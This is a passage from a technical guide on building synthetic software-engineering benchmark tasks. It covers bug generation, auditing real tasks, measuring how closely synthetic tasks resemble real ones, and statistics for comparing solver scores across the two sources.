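Transplanting recreates a known problem in another project. According to *SWE-at-Scale*, SWE-Mirror extracts the behaviour behind an existing issue and uses new code to recreate the problem in a repository with similar functions and a working environment, so the builder doesn't have to install the original project. The resulting collection has about 60,000 bugs.

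Moving a bug into different code can make it much easier or much harder to repair, even when its cause stays the same. *BloomAPR* (Ma, Shin and colleagues, 2026) took bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and recreated their causes in small, single-file programs and in other real projects. Automated repair systems produced patches that passed the tests for 54% to 83% of the original bugs, 72% to 94% of the bugs in the small programs, and 3% to 23% of those in the other real projects.

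*SWE-at-Scale* instead teaches a model what real bugs look like by reversing real fixes. It starts with more than 134,000 pairs of issues and fixes from four existing collections and removes every repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified. For each remaining fix, it recovers the file before and after the repair and computes the change that turns the repaired file back into the faulty one. It discards changes that are mostly comments, imports or formatting, and checks that each patch applies cleanly in both directions. After balancing and manual inspection, the sample contains 13,407 reversed fixes from 688 repositories.

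They fine-tuned a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on these examples. The model receives a complete, correct file, chooses where and how to break it, and outputs the change. A second version describes the bug in words, and another model then follows the description as an ordinary editing instruction. The other model isn't told that the edit will introduce a bug, which stops it from falling back on its own idea of a typical bug. The faults are often harder for solvers to repair than those in the real tasks, so learning from real fixes does not by itself produce faults of the same difficulty.

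Costs differ greatly between these methods. The average number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, needed for one task in the *SWE-at-Scale* experiments was:

| Method | Tokens per task |
|---|---|
| Model edit | 4,500 to 10,200 |
| Reversed fixes, direct version | 17,450 |
| Model rewrite | 34,900 to 62,800 |
| Feature addition | 2.29 million |

Feature addition uses about 130 times as many tokens as the reversed-fix model, because an agent has to explore a project, plan a feature and build it, and the new feature often breaks nothing. The figure for reversed fixes excludes training the model, which was done once on a single graphics processor.

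### From a correct file to a finished task

A fault from Pham and colleagues shows how the steps fit together and where a builder can control them. It concerns pydantic, a Python library that checks and converts data. The correct file contains a class called `Base64Encoder`, which uses Python's `encodebytes` and `decodebytes` functions to convert data to and from Base64, a way of writing arbitrary bytes as plain text.

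The builder first records the seed and the location, here the version of pydantic, the file and the class. This lets others reproduce the task and makes comparisons with real tasks fairer. The *SWE-at-Scale* experiments gave every method the same file and project version as a real task from SWE-bench Verified. They also restricted model edits and rewrites to the functions or classes that the real fix had changed. Without this control, scores could differ simply because the synthetic faults were in easier files.

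The model then receives the class with its method bodies removed and rewrites them, this time using `b64encode` and `b64decode`. These are reasonable choices, and the code runs. But `b64encode` leaves out the line breaks that `encodebytes` inserts within and at the end of its output, so the result is slightly different.

At this step the builder can limit the size of the edit. Yang and colleagues do so indirectly, by keeping each single fault within one function or class. A builder could set a stricter limit in lines, for instance by rejecting any change longer than 95% of the real patches in the same category. For rewrites, though, this would also reject small mistakes inside long replacements.

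The builder can also control the mix of fault types. Suppose half of the real bugs are logic errors, 30% are interface errors and 20% are other types. A generator produces 1,000 usable faults, of which 800 are logic errors, 100 are interface errors and 100 are other types. To match the real shares, the builder can keep at most 100 / 0.30, or 333 tasks, because the interface errors run out first, and must discard the other two thirds. *SWE-at-Scale* instead balances the types in its training data as far as the supply allows. This gives a model more practice on rare faults, but it does not make the mix of finished tasks match the mix in real work.

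The builder then runs pydantic's tests on the correct and the changed code. `test_construct_nested` passes on the correct code and fails on the changed code, which makes it the pass-to-fail test. Running the tests several times on both versions would rule out a test that fails at random. A failing test does not prove that the fault is interesting, since replacing the whole function with an empty body would also make the test fail. *SWE-at-Scale* therefore also rejected trivial changes by hand.

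Pham and colleagues stop here and give the solver the log of the failed test, but a SWE-bench-style task also needs an issue. In SWE-smith, a model receives the change, the source of one failing test and the test output, then writes an issue that includes code to reproduce the problem. For the pydantic fault, an acceptable issue might read, "Base64 fields no longer end with a line break, so new values don't match the ones we saved last month." Adding that the class should call `encodebytes` would give away the answer.

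How much an issue reveals affects how often a model solves the task. Yang and colleagues took 600 undone pull requests that had original issues and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet four versions of the task description. It produced 390 successful solutions when it saw a failing test and its output, 328 with a model-written issue, 319 with the original issue and 259 with a fixed template. The tasks were about as difficult with model-written issues as with the originals, and noticeably easier when the model saw the test.

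Hiding the change from the model that writes the issue reduces the risk of a leak, but the issue may not resemble one a user would write. In BugPilot, the model works from the output of the failed tests, and some of its reports read like summaries of that output. In one, the model wrote that three examples in the documentation of tldextract, a library for splitting web addresses, fail an automatic check, but that the library itself seems to work. Few users would notice or report this. It may be better to show the model the change, ask it to describe only what a user would see, and then search the report for function names that appear in the reference patch but not in the symptoms. As another check for leaks, a second model could try to guess the fix from the report alone.

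The finished task consists of the faulty version of pydantic, the report, the reversed change as a reference patch, and the test suite as the oracle. Developers wrote the tests and nearly all the code, but no developer made this mistake or reported it.

Even if the report doesn't reveal the fix, a solver with internet access could download the correct file from the project's published code and copy the class. The snapshot's version history can also expose the correct file if the builder adds the fault without removing the earlier version. Xu and colleagues run every solver in a container with no network access, which prevents the download, but a model may still recall the file if it saw it in training.

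## Checking that synthetic tasks look like real ones

To check whether synthetic tasks are realistic, a builder first needs to audit real tasks of the same category to use as a reference set. The audit is necessary because some real tasks are faulty. Suppose 30% of the real tasks have tests that reject every reasonable answer, and a solver passes 60% of the rest. It would score 42% on the whole set, so synthetic tasks of the right difficulty but without such faults would look 18 points too easy.

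### Auditing the reference set

*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, along with the developers' discussions, and found that the issue and the pull request didn't match in 68 of them (13.6%). In 22 tasks, the pull request did more than the issue asked. For example, one change to the documentation tool Sphinx resolved three issues, but the solver sees only one of them. In 30 tasks, the developers' own patch was incomplete or introduced a new bug. In 18, important details emerged only in a later discussion, which the solver never sees. Some tasks had more than one of these problems.

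Mismatches are most common among the tasks that look hardest. Of the 34 tasks that none of the 131 agents on the leaderboard had solved, 14 (41%) were mismatched, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Removing all 68 mismatched tasks raised pass rates by an average of 2.8 points and changed the rank of 84 agents, mostly by one or two places. Mismatches also distort comparisons of how real and synthetic tasks look. If a pull request resolves three issues but the task describes only one, the patch is larger than the task requires, and making synthetic patches equally large would copy that flaw.

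Weak tests let wrong answers pass. In one task from the web framework Django, the code must give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The project's test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed although they would fail on a numeric password. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to look for such gaps. The model first wrote extra tests for the code around each fix. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them.

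The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the top 30 agents' 11,041 passing patches in SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place. Yu and colleagues report a rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards of 0.82 in their main results and 0.79 in an appendix, but the ranks they list give 0.83. For anyone using these tasks as a reference, the drop of nearly 15 points in the average score is more serious than the changes in rank, because the 30 agents had started within 8.4 points of one another.

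Stronger tests can be too strict. When Yu and colleagues checked the new tests by hand, they had to correct those for 53 tasks because they required details specific to the developers' own patch. Their method cost about $5 for each task whose tests it strengthened, so a builder with a few dozen real tasks can afford it, but someone still has to review the results.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks in their repositories, a researcher made the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged task, and their count was 249. The faults were of four main kinds:

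- tests that insist on details the request doesn't mention
- requests that leave out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer
- tests that check only part of the requested feature
- requests that point towards the wrong behaviour

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it. The true share could be higher, because only the flagged tasks received the deeper review. The engineers chose incomplete tests as the main fault more than twice as often as the agent-assisted review did, which is a reason not to leave an audit entirely to models.

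The choice of tasks to audit affects which faults turn up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier audit of the 138 tasks in that benchmark that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct answers. Auditing failures is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but a poor way to find weak tests, because those make a task look easy. A builder should also read some tasks that nearly every solver passes and try a few deliberately wrong patches on them.

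Some of the faults these audits find are normal in developers' work, such as vague requests and changes of mind during the discussion. If a builder drops every task with a vague request, the reference set becomes tidier than real work, and tidy synthetic tasks will match it too easily. It is better to keep two lists: one of all genuine requests, for comparing requests, and one of only the tasks with a sound patch and fair tests, for comparing patches and scores.

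### Choosing features before looking at the data

Any two sets of tasks will match on some features and differ on others, so a builder who chooses the features afterwards can support almost any conclusion. For tasks graded by tests, a reasonable list to write down beforehand is:

- the number of files and lines in the reference patch
- the type of fault
- the number of tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it
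- the length of the request
- the kinds of information in the request, such as symptoms, causes and file names

Comparing what issue reports describe takes more work than counting words, but it can expose leaked answers. According to *SWE-Hub*, real reports typically focus more on visible symptoms and evidence for reproducing them than on causes, so a synthetic set in which most reports name the faulty function would stand out.

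Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, show how much the choice of features matters. They built a training collection from real pull requests and synthetic bugs. Some of the bugs came from a model rewriting functions, and others from rule-based changes to the code. They report these averages per task:

| Feature | 18,409 real tasks | 13,710 synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the request | 135 | 168 |
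| Failing tests that the fix must repair | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Passing tests that must keep passing | 74.6 | 41.2 |
| Files in the reference patch | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate places changed | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| Lines changed | 138.0 | 18.8 |

The real patches change seven times as many lines as the synthetic ones, and they spread over several files, while the synthetic ones stay in one. A builder who compared only the length of the requests and the number of failing tests might have missed this difference. Tao and colleagues see the two sources as complementary, with real tasks supplying complexity and synthetic ones quantity. That makes sense for training, but in a benchmark the synthetic tasks would leave out most bug fixes that involve several files.

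The averages may exaggerate the gap in patch size, since a few very large pull requests can account for much of the 138-line average. The average patch in the original SWE-bench changes only 33 lines. Medians would better represent the typical task and are easy to publish alongside the averages.

The builder also has to compare real and synthetic tasks within the same category. Suppose that bug fixes change 10 lines on average and new features change 100, whether the tasks are real or synthetic. If 80% of the real tasks but only 20% of the synthetic ones are bug fixes, and the rest are new features, the real tasks average 28 changed lines and the synthetic tasks average 82. The whole gap comes from the different mix of categories, and it disappears when the builder compares real bug fixes with synthetic ones.

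### How large a difference is large?

Statistical significance is a poor guide here. With more than 10,000 tasks on each side, a trivial difference will be significant, and with ten tasks a large one may not be. An effect size measures the difference itself. A common one is the standardised difference:

d = (synthetic average − real average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies among tasks from the same source. The synthetic requests in SWE-Lego are on average 33 words longer than the real ones. If s were 60 words, d would be 0.55, a noticeable shift. If s were 300 words, d would be 0.11, and the two sets would overlap almost completely. Tao and colleagues' table gives averages but no measure of spread, so we can't tell from it which value of s is closer to the truth.

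To judge whether a value of d is large, it helps to know how much collections of real tasks differ from one another. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* provides such figures for 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. It describes each reference patch on three axes:

- **Spread** is the share of the repository's directories that the patch reaches.
- **Novelty** is the number of added lines divided by all added and deleted lines. A patch that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces ten lines with ten others scores 0.5.
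- **Centrality** combines four measures of the code that the patch touches: how many modules depend on it, how many it depends on, how often developers have changed it recently, and how large and complex its functions are.

The analysis counted two benchmarks as different on an axis only if the difference was significant and d was at least 0.2 in either direction. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two axes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mostly of real bug fixes from GitHub.

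A synthetic set with a d of 0.2 may therefore be no further from the reference set than another collection of real tasks would be. A builder can measure the gap between two real collections of the same category and check whether the synthetic tasks are much further away, instead of relying on a fixed threshold. This also guards against an unusual reference set. A builder who had only SWE-Gym Lite could otherwise reproduce the peculiarities of its few projects.

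### Measuring the distance between two mixes

Fault type has no average, so it needs a different measure. The total variation distance adds up the differences between the real and synthetic shares, ignoring their signs, and halves the result:

D = ½ × (sum of |real share − synthetic share| over all types)

D is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no type in common. It is also the smallest share of synthetic tasks that would have to change type to make the mixes match. The generator in the earlier example, which produced too many logic errors, gives:

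| Fault type | Real tasks | Synthetic tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic errors | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Interface errors | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Other | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 60 points, so D is 0.30. Nearly a third of the synthetic tasks have the wrong type.

Even if the synthetic mix matched real work perfectly, a random sample of 50 real tasks would on average be about 0.08 away from it by chance, and a sample of ten about 0.17. A distance of 0.30 is therefore strong evidence of a mismatch if the sample has 50 tasks, but rather weak evidence if it has ten.

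A rare type can also nearly disappear while the distance stays small. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes a program that puts bugs into correct solutions to exercises in the programming language Prolog, choosing bug types in proportion to students' real mistakes. For most types, the synthetic share came within two percentage points of the real one. But mistakes involving the "cut", a command that stops Prolog from searching for further answers, made up 6.9% of the students' bugs and only 1.3% of the 16,000 synthetic ones. This difference adds less than 0.03 to the distance, even though the share of a typical beginner's mistake fell by more than four fifths. Builders should publish the share of each type as well as the total distance.

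Synthetic bugs can match real ones in type and still differ in other ways. Sonwane and colleagues used a model to sort the bugs in BugPilot by type, and they report that the mix matches that of real bugs. But the patches that introduce the BugPilot bugs are far larger than real fixes.

Questions about code have no fault types, so a benchmark builder has to group them some other way. For *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) converted 1.69 million GitHub issues into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, and clustered them. GPT-4.1 labelled the clusters, and people refined the labels into 48 topics. Claude Code then wrote questions for each topic with 20 real issues as context. After filtering and human editing, the benchmark has 260 questions, with four to nine on each topic.

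This method ensures that the benchmark covers topics that builders might otherwise overlook, such as configuration. Like DevBench, though, the benchmark is balanced, so a rare topic gets about as many questions as a common one. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the coverage with a t-SNE plot, which reduces the embeddings to two dimensions. Such a plot can reveal an empty region, but it can't replace measuring the distance between embeddings, because points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the original data. The topics also come from issues, where people mostly report problems and request features, so they may differ from what developers ask about when they want code explained.

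### Training a classifier to tell the sources apart

Comparing features one at a time can miss odd combinations. A synthetic set might have the right number of short requests and the right number of small patches, but always pair one with the other. A classifier test can use all the features together. It is one of many methods that *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reviews, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets it out in five steps:

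1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic tasks and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Measure how often it is right on the tasks set aside.
5. Calculate how likely it would be to do that well by guessing.

If the sources are indistinguishable, the classifier should be right about half the time. Suppose a builder has 200 real and 200 synthetic tasks with the fault types in the table above, and sets aside 100 of each for testing. A classifier that sees only the fault type does best by guessing "synthetic" for every logic error and "real" for everything else. It will be right on about 80 of the synthetic tasks and 50 of the real ones, or 65% overall. Random guessing on 200 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points, so 65% is more than four standard errors above chance. A result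 of 53% could easily be due to chance.

The best average accuracy any classifier can achieve is ½ × (1 + D), where D is the total variation distance. When D is 0.30, this gives the same 65%.

The test is of little use for the smallest categories. With ten real tasks, a builder might train the classifier on five from each source and test it on another five from each. Guessing gets at least eight of the ten test tasks right slightly more than 5% of the time, so the classifier would need to get nine right to give convincing evidence. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) also describes this kind of test as unsuitable for small data sets, because the test can't use the full sample to compute the result.

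High classifier accuracy shows that real and synthetic tasks differ, but the difference may be unimportant. The classifier may be relying on details of particular projects, or on the fact that model-written requests contain more headings. The builder can prevent the first problem by taking both kinds of task from the same repositories and keeping each repository entirely in either the training set or the test set. The builder can address the second by checking which features the classifier relied on, removing the headings and running the test again. If the classifier still succeeds because synthetic patches are too small, the generator needs changing.

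A low accuracy is also inconclusive, since a stronger classifier, or one given more features, might have detected a difference. Reporting the features and the type of classifier with the result at least lets others try to get a higher accuracy.

### Asking people to tell them apart

Pham and colleagues ran a similar test with people. Eleven participants with Python experience labelled bugs as real or synthetic. The bugs came from a pool of 200 real ones and 200 that a model had made by rewriting code. For each bug, participants saw the faulty code, a working fix, the error log and a short description. Of their 377 answers, 208 (55.17%) were right, which Pham and colleagues describe as "only slightly above random guessing".

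That fairly describes the size of the result, but the result is not clearly consistent with guessing. If the answers were independent guesses, their standard error would be √(0.25/377), or 2.6 percentage points, so 55.17% is two standard errors above 50%. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50% slightly less than 5% of the time.

However, the answers are unlikely to be independent. Each participant gave about 34, and someone who relies on a good or bad rule of thumb will be right or wrong repeatedly. Even a correlation of 0.03 between answers from the same person would roughly double the variance, leaving the result only 1.4 standard errors above chance. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 60%, and allowing for correlation widens it, so the study can't show whether people can tell these bugs apart.

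Participants were right about 64.8% of the real bugs and 45.1% of the synthetic ones. Pham and colleagues suggest that participants recognised real bugs reasonably well, but much of this success came from a tendency to answer "real", which they did about 60% of the time overall and for 55% of the synthetic bugs. They called real bugs "real" 10 percentage points more often than synthetic ones, which is again a difference of about two standard errors if the answers are independent.

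The study also provides little evidence about whether the requests are realistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the descriptions for both real and synthetic bugs, which would have reduced differences between how people and models report a problem. A better study would show participants the request exactly as a solver receives it, and would use more people with fewer answers from each. It would need nearly 800 independent answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 55% from guessing.

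### When a real issue is an unrealistic request

A synthetic request could closely match GitHub issues and still not resemble what developers type to a coding agent. *RealSWE* compares the opening requests from 718 sessions in SWE-chat with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Among the developers' requests, 88% stated only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with an extra such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The developers' requests were also mostly casual (87%), while the benchmark descriptions were mostly formal (94%).

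*RealSWE* then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the developers' requests in content and tone, keeping the code and tests the same. Across seven models, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops of 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. None of the seven was among the strongest models of the time, which may be better at inferring what a short request leaves out.

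Further experiments with four of the models tested content and tone separately. Changing the tone alone made no consistent difference. For bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, system details and other extras changed the score by only 1.8 points on average. Removing the description of the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8 points. Builders comparing requests should therefore count the kinds of information in each, and treat length and tone as secondary.

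*RealSWE* also reports that realistic requests change the models' ranking, but the evidence is weak. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second by overtaking two models that had been at most one point ahead. *RealSWE* reports that the score difference between MiMo and one of those models, Qwen3.7 Plus, changed by 3.7 points and calls this significant, but the average scores in its table give a change of only 1.5 points.

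In a related approach, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang's *Saving SWE-Bench* used patterns from real developers' interactions to turn existing tasks into user-style requests, according to *RealSWE*. It changed several properties of the requests at once, so a change in performance is hard to attribute to any one of them.

The tests may account for some of the drop in *RealSWE*. The requests lost details while the hidden tests stayed the same, so a solver could do something sensible and still fail. OpenAI found unstated requirements like these, among other faults, in SWE-Bench Pro. Short requests are normal in practice, but a benchmark shouldn't grade a solver on details that it can't find in the request or the code. Developers can also follow a short first message with corrections or answers to the agent's questions. *RealSWE* kept only the opening request of each session, so its solvers had less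 information than a real agent often would.

Synthetic requests should be compared with the kind of real requests the benchmark is meant to represent. GitHub issues are a natural reference for an agent that picks up issues from a project's public page, while session logs are better for an assistant that takes instructions from developers. The generic test-writing requests in SWE-Compass would look out of place among GitHub issues, but they may be fairly realistic compared with session logs.

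### What resemblance cannot establish

If a builder filters synthetic tasks until a feature matches real tasks, the match is no longer evidence of realism. For example, rejecting every patch above a certain length will make the average patch size match without making the remaining bugs more realistic. One remedy is to leave some features out of the filtering and compare them only once the set is final. The builder might filter by patch size and fault type, then compare the number of failing tests and the content of the requests.

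Other properties are hard to measure. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* acknowledges that its profiles leave out ambiguous requirements, specialist knowledge and interactions that appear only when a program runs. For example, one bug might make a list stop one item too early, and another might apply the wrong tax rule to overseas customers. Both could cause the same number of test failures and need a one-line fix in an equally central file, but to fix the second, the solver has to know or find the tax rule.

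Counting tests doesn't measure their quality either, because two sets of tasks can have the same number of tests per task and still differ in how many wrong answers those tests let through. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, even though the second benchmark is much harder for agents.

An obvious difference between real and synthetic tasks, such as the casual tone in *RealSWE*, may hardly affect the scores. A benchmark builder can only find out which differences matter by running solvers on both kinds of task.

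## Checking that models score the same way on both

To compare scores, a builder needs an overlap set of real and synthetic tasks from the same category, which the same solvers attempt with the same tools and limits. The synthetic tasks may be easier or harder for every solver, which misleads readers about how much real work an agent can do. They may also suit some solvers better than others, which misleads readers choosing between agents.

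### The source effect

Let R_A be solver A's pass rate on the real tasks of a category, and S_A its pass rate on the synthetic ones. A's source effect is the difference:

e_A = S_A − R_A

If another solver, B, has a different source effect, the effect is uneven. The size of the unevenness is

e_A − e_B = (S_A − S_B) − (R_A − R_B)

The right-hand side is the change in A's lead over B from real tasks to synthetic ones. If the two source effects are equal, the lead and the ranking stay the same, however large the effects are. If A leads by 10 points on the real tasks, B overtakes it on the synthetic ones only if B's source effect exceeds A's by more than 10 points. In the invented test-writing example, the tiny functions raised both solvers' scores by 30 points and left A 20 points ahead. The deleted tests raised A's score by 10 points and B's by 50, so A ended up 20 points behind.

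Sonwane and colleagues report scores for several models from 2025, all run with the same agent software on two collections of real bugs and three synthetic sets. For R2E-Gym, a program reversed developers' commits and a model wrote the requests. The "planted bugs" come from an agent told to break the code on purpose.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym (real) | 63.5% | 68.7% | 5.2 points |
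| SWE-bench Verified (real) | 66.9% | 65.7% | −1.2 points |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 11.6 points |
| Planted bugs | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.2 points |
| Feature addition | 41.4% | 53.4% | 12.0 points |

With R2E-Gym as the reference, feature addition has a source effect of −22.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and −15.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5's lead is 6 to 8 points larger on each synthetic set than on R2E-Gym, even though Claude Sonnet 4 made two of those sets. But the lead also differs by 6.4 points between the two real collections. With SWE-bench Verified as the reference, the two models' source effects would have differed by 13 to 14 points, and the ranking would have reversed. As with patch sizes, it helps to know how much two real collections differ before attributing a difference to the synthetic tasks.

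### Effects near the ceiling

Models' scores can't always shift by the same number of points between real and synthetic tasks. If the synthetic tasks are easier, a model that passes 50% of the real ones can gain 10 points, but one that passes 95% can gain at most 5.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, offers a scale without this limit. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the simplest version, the Rasch model:

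log(p / (1 − p)) = ability + easiness

Here p is the chance that a particular solver passes a particular task, and the left-hand side is called the log-odds. Suppose all the real tasks are equally hard and the synthetic ones are harder by one unit of log-odds. A solver at 97% drops to 92%, one at 90% drops to 77%, and one at 50% drops to 27%. The source effects of −5, −13 and −23 points look very uneven, but the solvers' ranking stays the same.

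Under the Rasch model, a more able solver has a better chance on every task. But real solvers can have particular strengths, so different tasks can favour different solvers. This can reverse a ranking, and changing the scale won't remove the reversal. A builder should therefore calculate source effects in both points and log-odds. Unevenness that appears only in points may be due to the ceiling.

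### Matching the tasks

If the real tasks come from difficult projects and the synthetic ones from easy projects, the source effect will include the difference between the projects. A matched design avoids this by pairing each real task with a similar synthetic one. For bug fixing, the builder applies the developers' fix to get a correct file, and a generator then puts a new fault into the same function. Both tasks share the repository, the file and the correct code.

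Each fault still has its own request and failing tests, which can also affect the score. If a user wrote the request for the real bug and a model wrote the one for the synthetic bug, the builder could have that model write both, so that any remaining difference in score can't come from who wrote the request. Yang and colleagues instead kept the same 600 faults and changed only the issue text. For code understanding, the matched tasks could be an expert's question and a model's question about the same pull request, graded the same way.

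Matching synthetic tasks to real bugs by file also hides any bias in which files the generator chooses. For example, the generator may normally choose simpler files than those where real bugs occur. A builder who wants to know how models score on the finished benchmark should also test them on a random sample of the generator's ordinary output.

Benchmark builders can catch errors in the method by testing it on a comparison where the answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Builders can similarly repeatedly split the real tasks at random into two halves and calculate a "source effect" between the halves each time. If the effect is significant in much more than 5% of the splits, something is wrong with the analysis.

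### How many tasks it takes

For unmatched tasks, the standard error of one solver's source effect is

√( p_R(1 − p_R)/n_R + p_S(1 − p_S)/n_S )

where p_R and p_S are the pass rates on real and synthetic tasks, and n_R and n_S are the numbers of tasks. With 50 tasks from each source and a pass rate of 40% on both, this is 9.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 19 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 740 tasks per source. By the sample-size formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing models, adapted to unmatched tasks, it takes about 1,500 per source to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points.

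Making more synthetic tasks narrows the interval only a little. With 50 real tasks and unlimited synthetic ones, it is still 14 points either way.

Matching helps if a solver that passes a real task also tends to pass its twin. If the correlation between the two results is r, the variance is multiplied by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and reduces the 19 points to 14. Results on two different faults in one file may be much less correlated, so the builder has to estimate r from the pairs.

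Averaging the source effect over several solvers also reduces its variance, but the gain is limited because solvers tend to fail the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The variance of the difference between two models of similar strength was usually about p(1 − p) per task, the same as for one model's score. If the two results were independent, it would be 2p(1 − p), so the lower figure implies a correlation of about 0.5 between solvers. With that correlation, averaging over k solvers multiplies the variance for one solver by (1 + 0.5(k − 1))/k, which is 0.54 for twelve solvers and never falls below 0.5.

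| Design, at a 40% pass rate | 95% interval with 50 tasks per source | Tasks per source for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One solver, unmatched | ±19 points | 740 |
| One solver, matched, r = 0.3 | ±16 points | 520 |
| One solver, matched, r = 0.5 | ±14 points | 370 |
| Twelve solvers, unmatched | ±14 points | 400 |
| Twelve solvers, matched, r = 0.5 | ±10 points | 200 |

In the last row, r is the correlation between the twelve solvers' average results on the two twins.

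Running each solver several times removes some of the noise caused by its inconsistency. In one of Miller's examples, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four runs halve the variance, and more runs can remove at most two thirds of it. If the variance fell by the same proportions here, the interval for one solver on 50 unmatched tasks would shrink from 19 points to 14 with four runs, and to 11 at best.

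These figures are for the size of the source effect. To measure its unevenness, the builder compares A's lead over B on the real tasks with its lead on the synthetic ones. By Wang's rule, each lead is about as noisy as a single score, so the unevenness also has an interval of about 19 points with 50 tasks per source, provided both solvers attempt the same tasks. Averaging over other solvers doesn't narrow this interval, but repeated runs can narrow it a lot. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks, Wang found that the standard error of the difference between two typical models was about 4 points with one run each and 1 to 2 points after averaging many runs.

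All of this assumes that tasks from the same source are independent. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions are about the same passage. If a builder makes four synthetic tasks from each real one, each group of five is one cluster, and the analysis should resample whole clusters. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, calculates clustered standard errors and the number of tasks needed.

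### Showing that an effect is small enough

With 50 tasks from each source, a significance test would miss a true source effect of 15 points about two times out of three, so finding no significant difference does not show that the sources are equivalent. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about comparing translation scores and uses an equivalence test instead.

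An equivalence test assumes that the effect is too large unless the data show otherwise. The builder first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable effect. Two one-sided tests then check whether the effect is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper limit. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside the margin.

The right margin depends on how people will use the scores. If readers will act on a 5-point lead between two agents, an unevenness of 5 points is too much. The limit on the size of the source effect comes from the earlier calculation of acceptable bias. It was 6 points for 50 real tasks, 200 synthetic tasks and a 40% pass rate.

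With 50 unmatched tasks per source, the 90% interval for the difference between one solver's scores on the two sources extends 16 points either way, so the builder could not show equivalence within 15 points even if the solver scored exactly the same on both. With twelve solvers and well-matched tasks, the interval extends about 8 points either way, which is still too wide for the 6-point margin. For one solver on unmatched tasks, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points requires about 1,640 tasks per source, even if the true difference is zero. A 10-point margin requires about 410.

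*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) has a good example of the test. It set a margin of 5 points in advance and compared several systems on the same 635 items. One system passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. The best system based on GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points to pass, which shows that the test doesn't pass every system.

Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins afterwards, as the smallest ones its data would satisfy, and does not call the results equivalent. A margin calculated this way rules out larger effects, but it can't establish that effects within the margin are small enough to ignore.

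### Tasks that favour some solvers over others

An average can hide tasks that favour different solvers, because their effects cancel out. Exam designers find such tasks by testing for differential item functioning. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) defines this as a difference in how people from different groups respond to a question when they have the same underlying ability. For example, a maths question about cricket may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if they are equally good at maths.

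In a coding benchmark, the groups can be families of solvers. A builder can use the Mantel–Haenszel method, one of the oldest, as follows:

1. Score every solver on the real tasks of the category and sort the solvers into bands of similar ability.
2. For one synthetic task, compare how often each family passes it within each band.
3. Combine the bands into a single odds ratio, which is 1 if equally able solvers do equally well.
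4. Repeat for the other tasks, and check whether the method flags synthetic tasks more often than real ones.

Suppose that each band contains ten solvers from family X and ten from family Y. In the upper band, eight from X and five from Y pass a task. In the lower band, four from X and two from Y pass it. Each band contributes a numerator (X passes × Y failures / solvers in the band) and a denominator (X failures × Y passes / solvers in the band). The odds ratio is

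(8 × 5/20 + 4 × 8/20) / (2 × 5/20 + 6 × 2/20) = 3.6/1.1 ≈ 3.3

The odds of passing are thus about three times as high for a solver from X as for an equally able one from Y.

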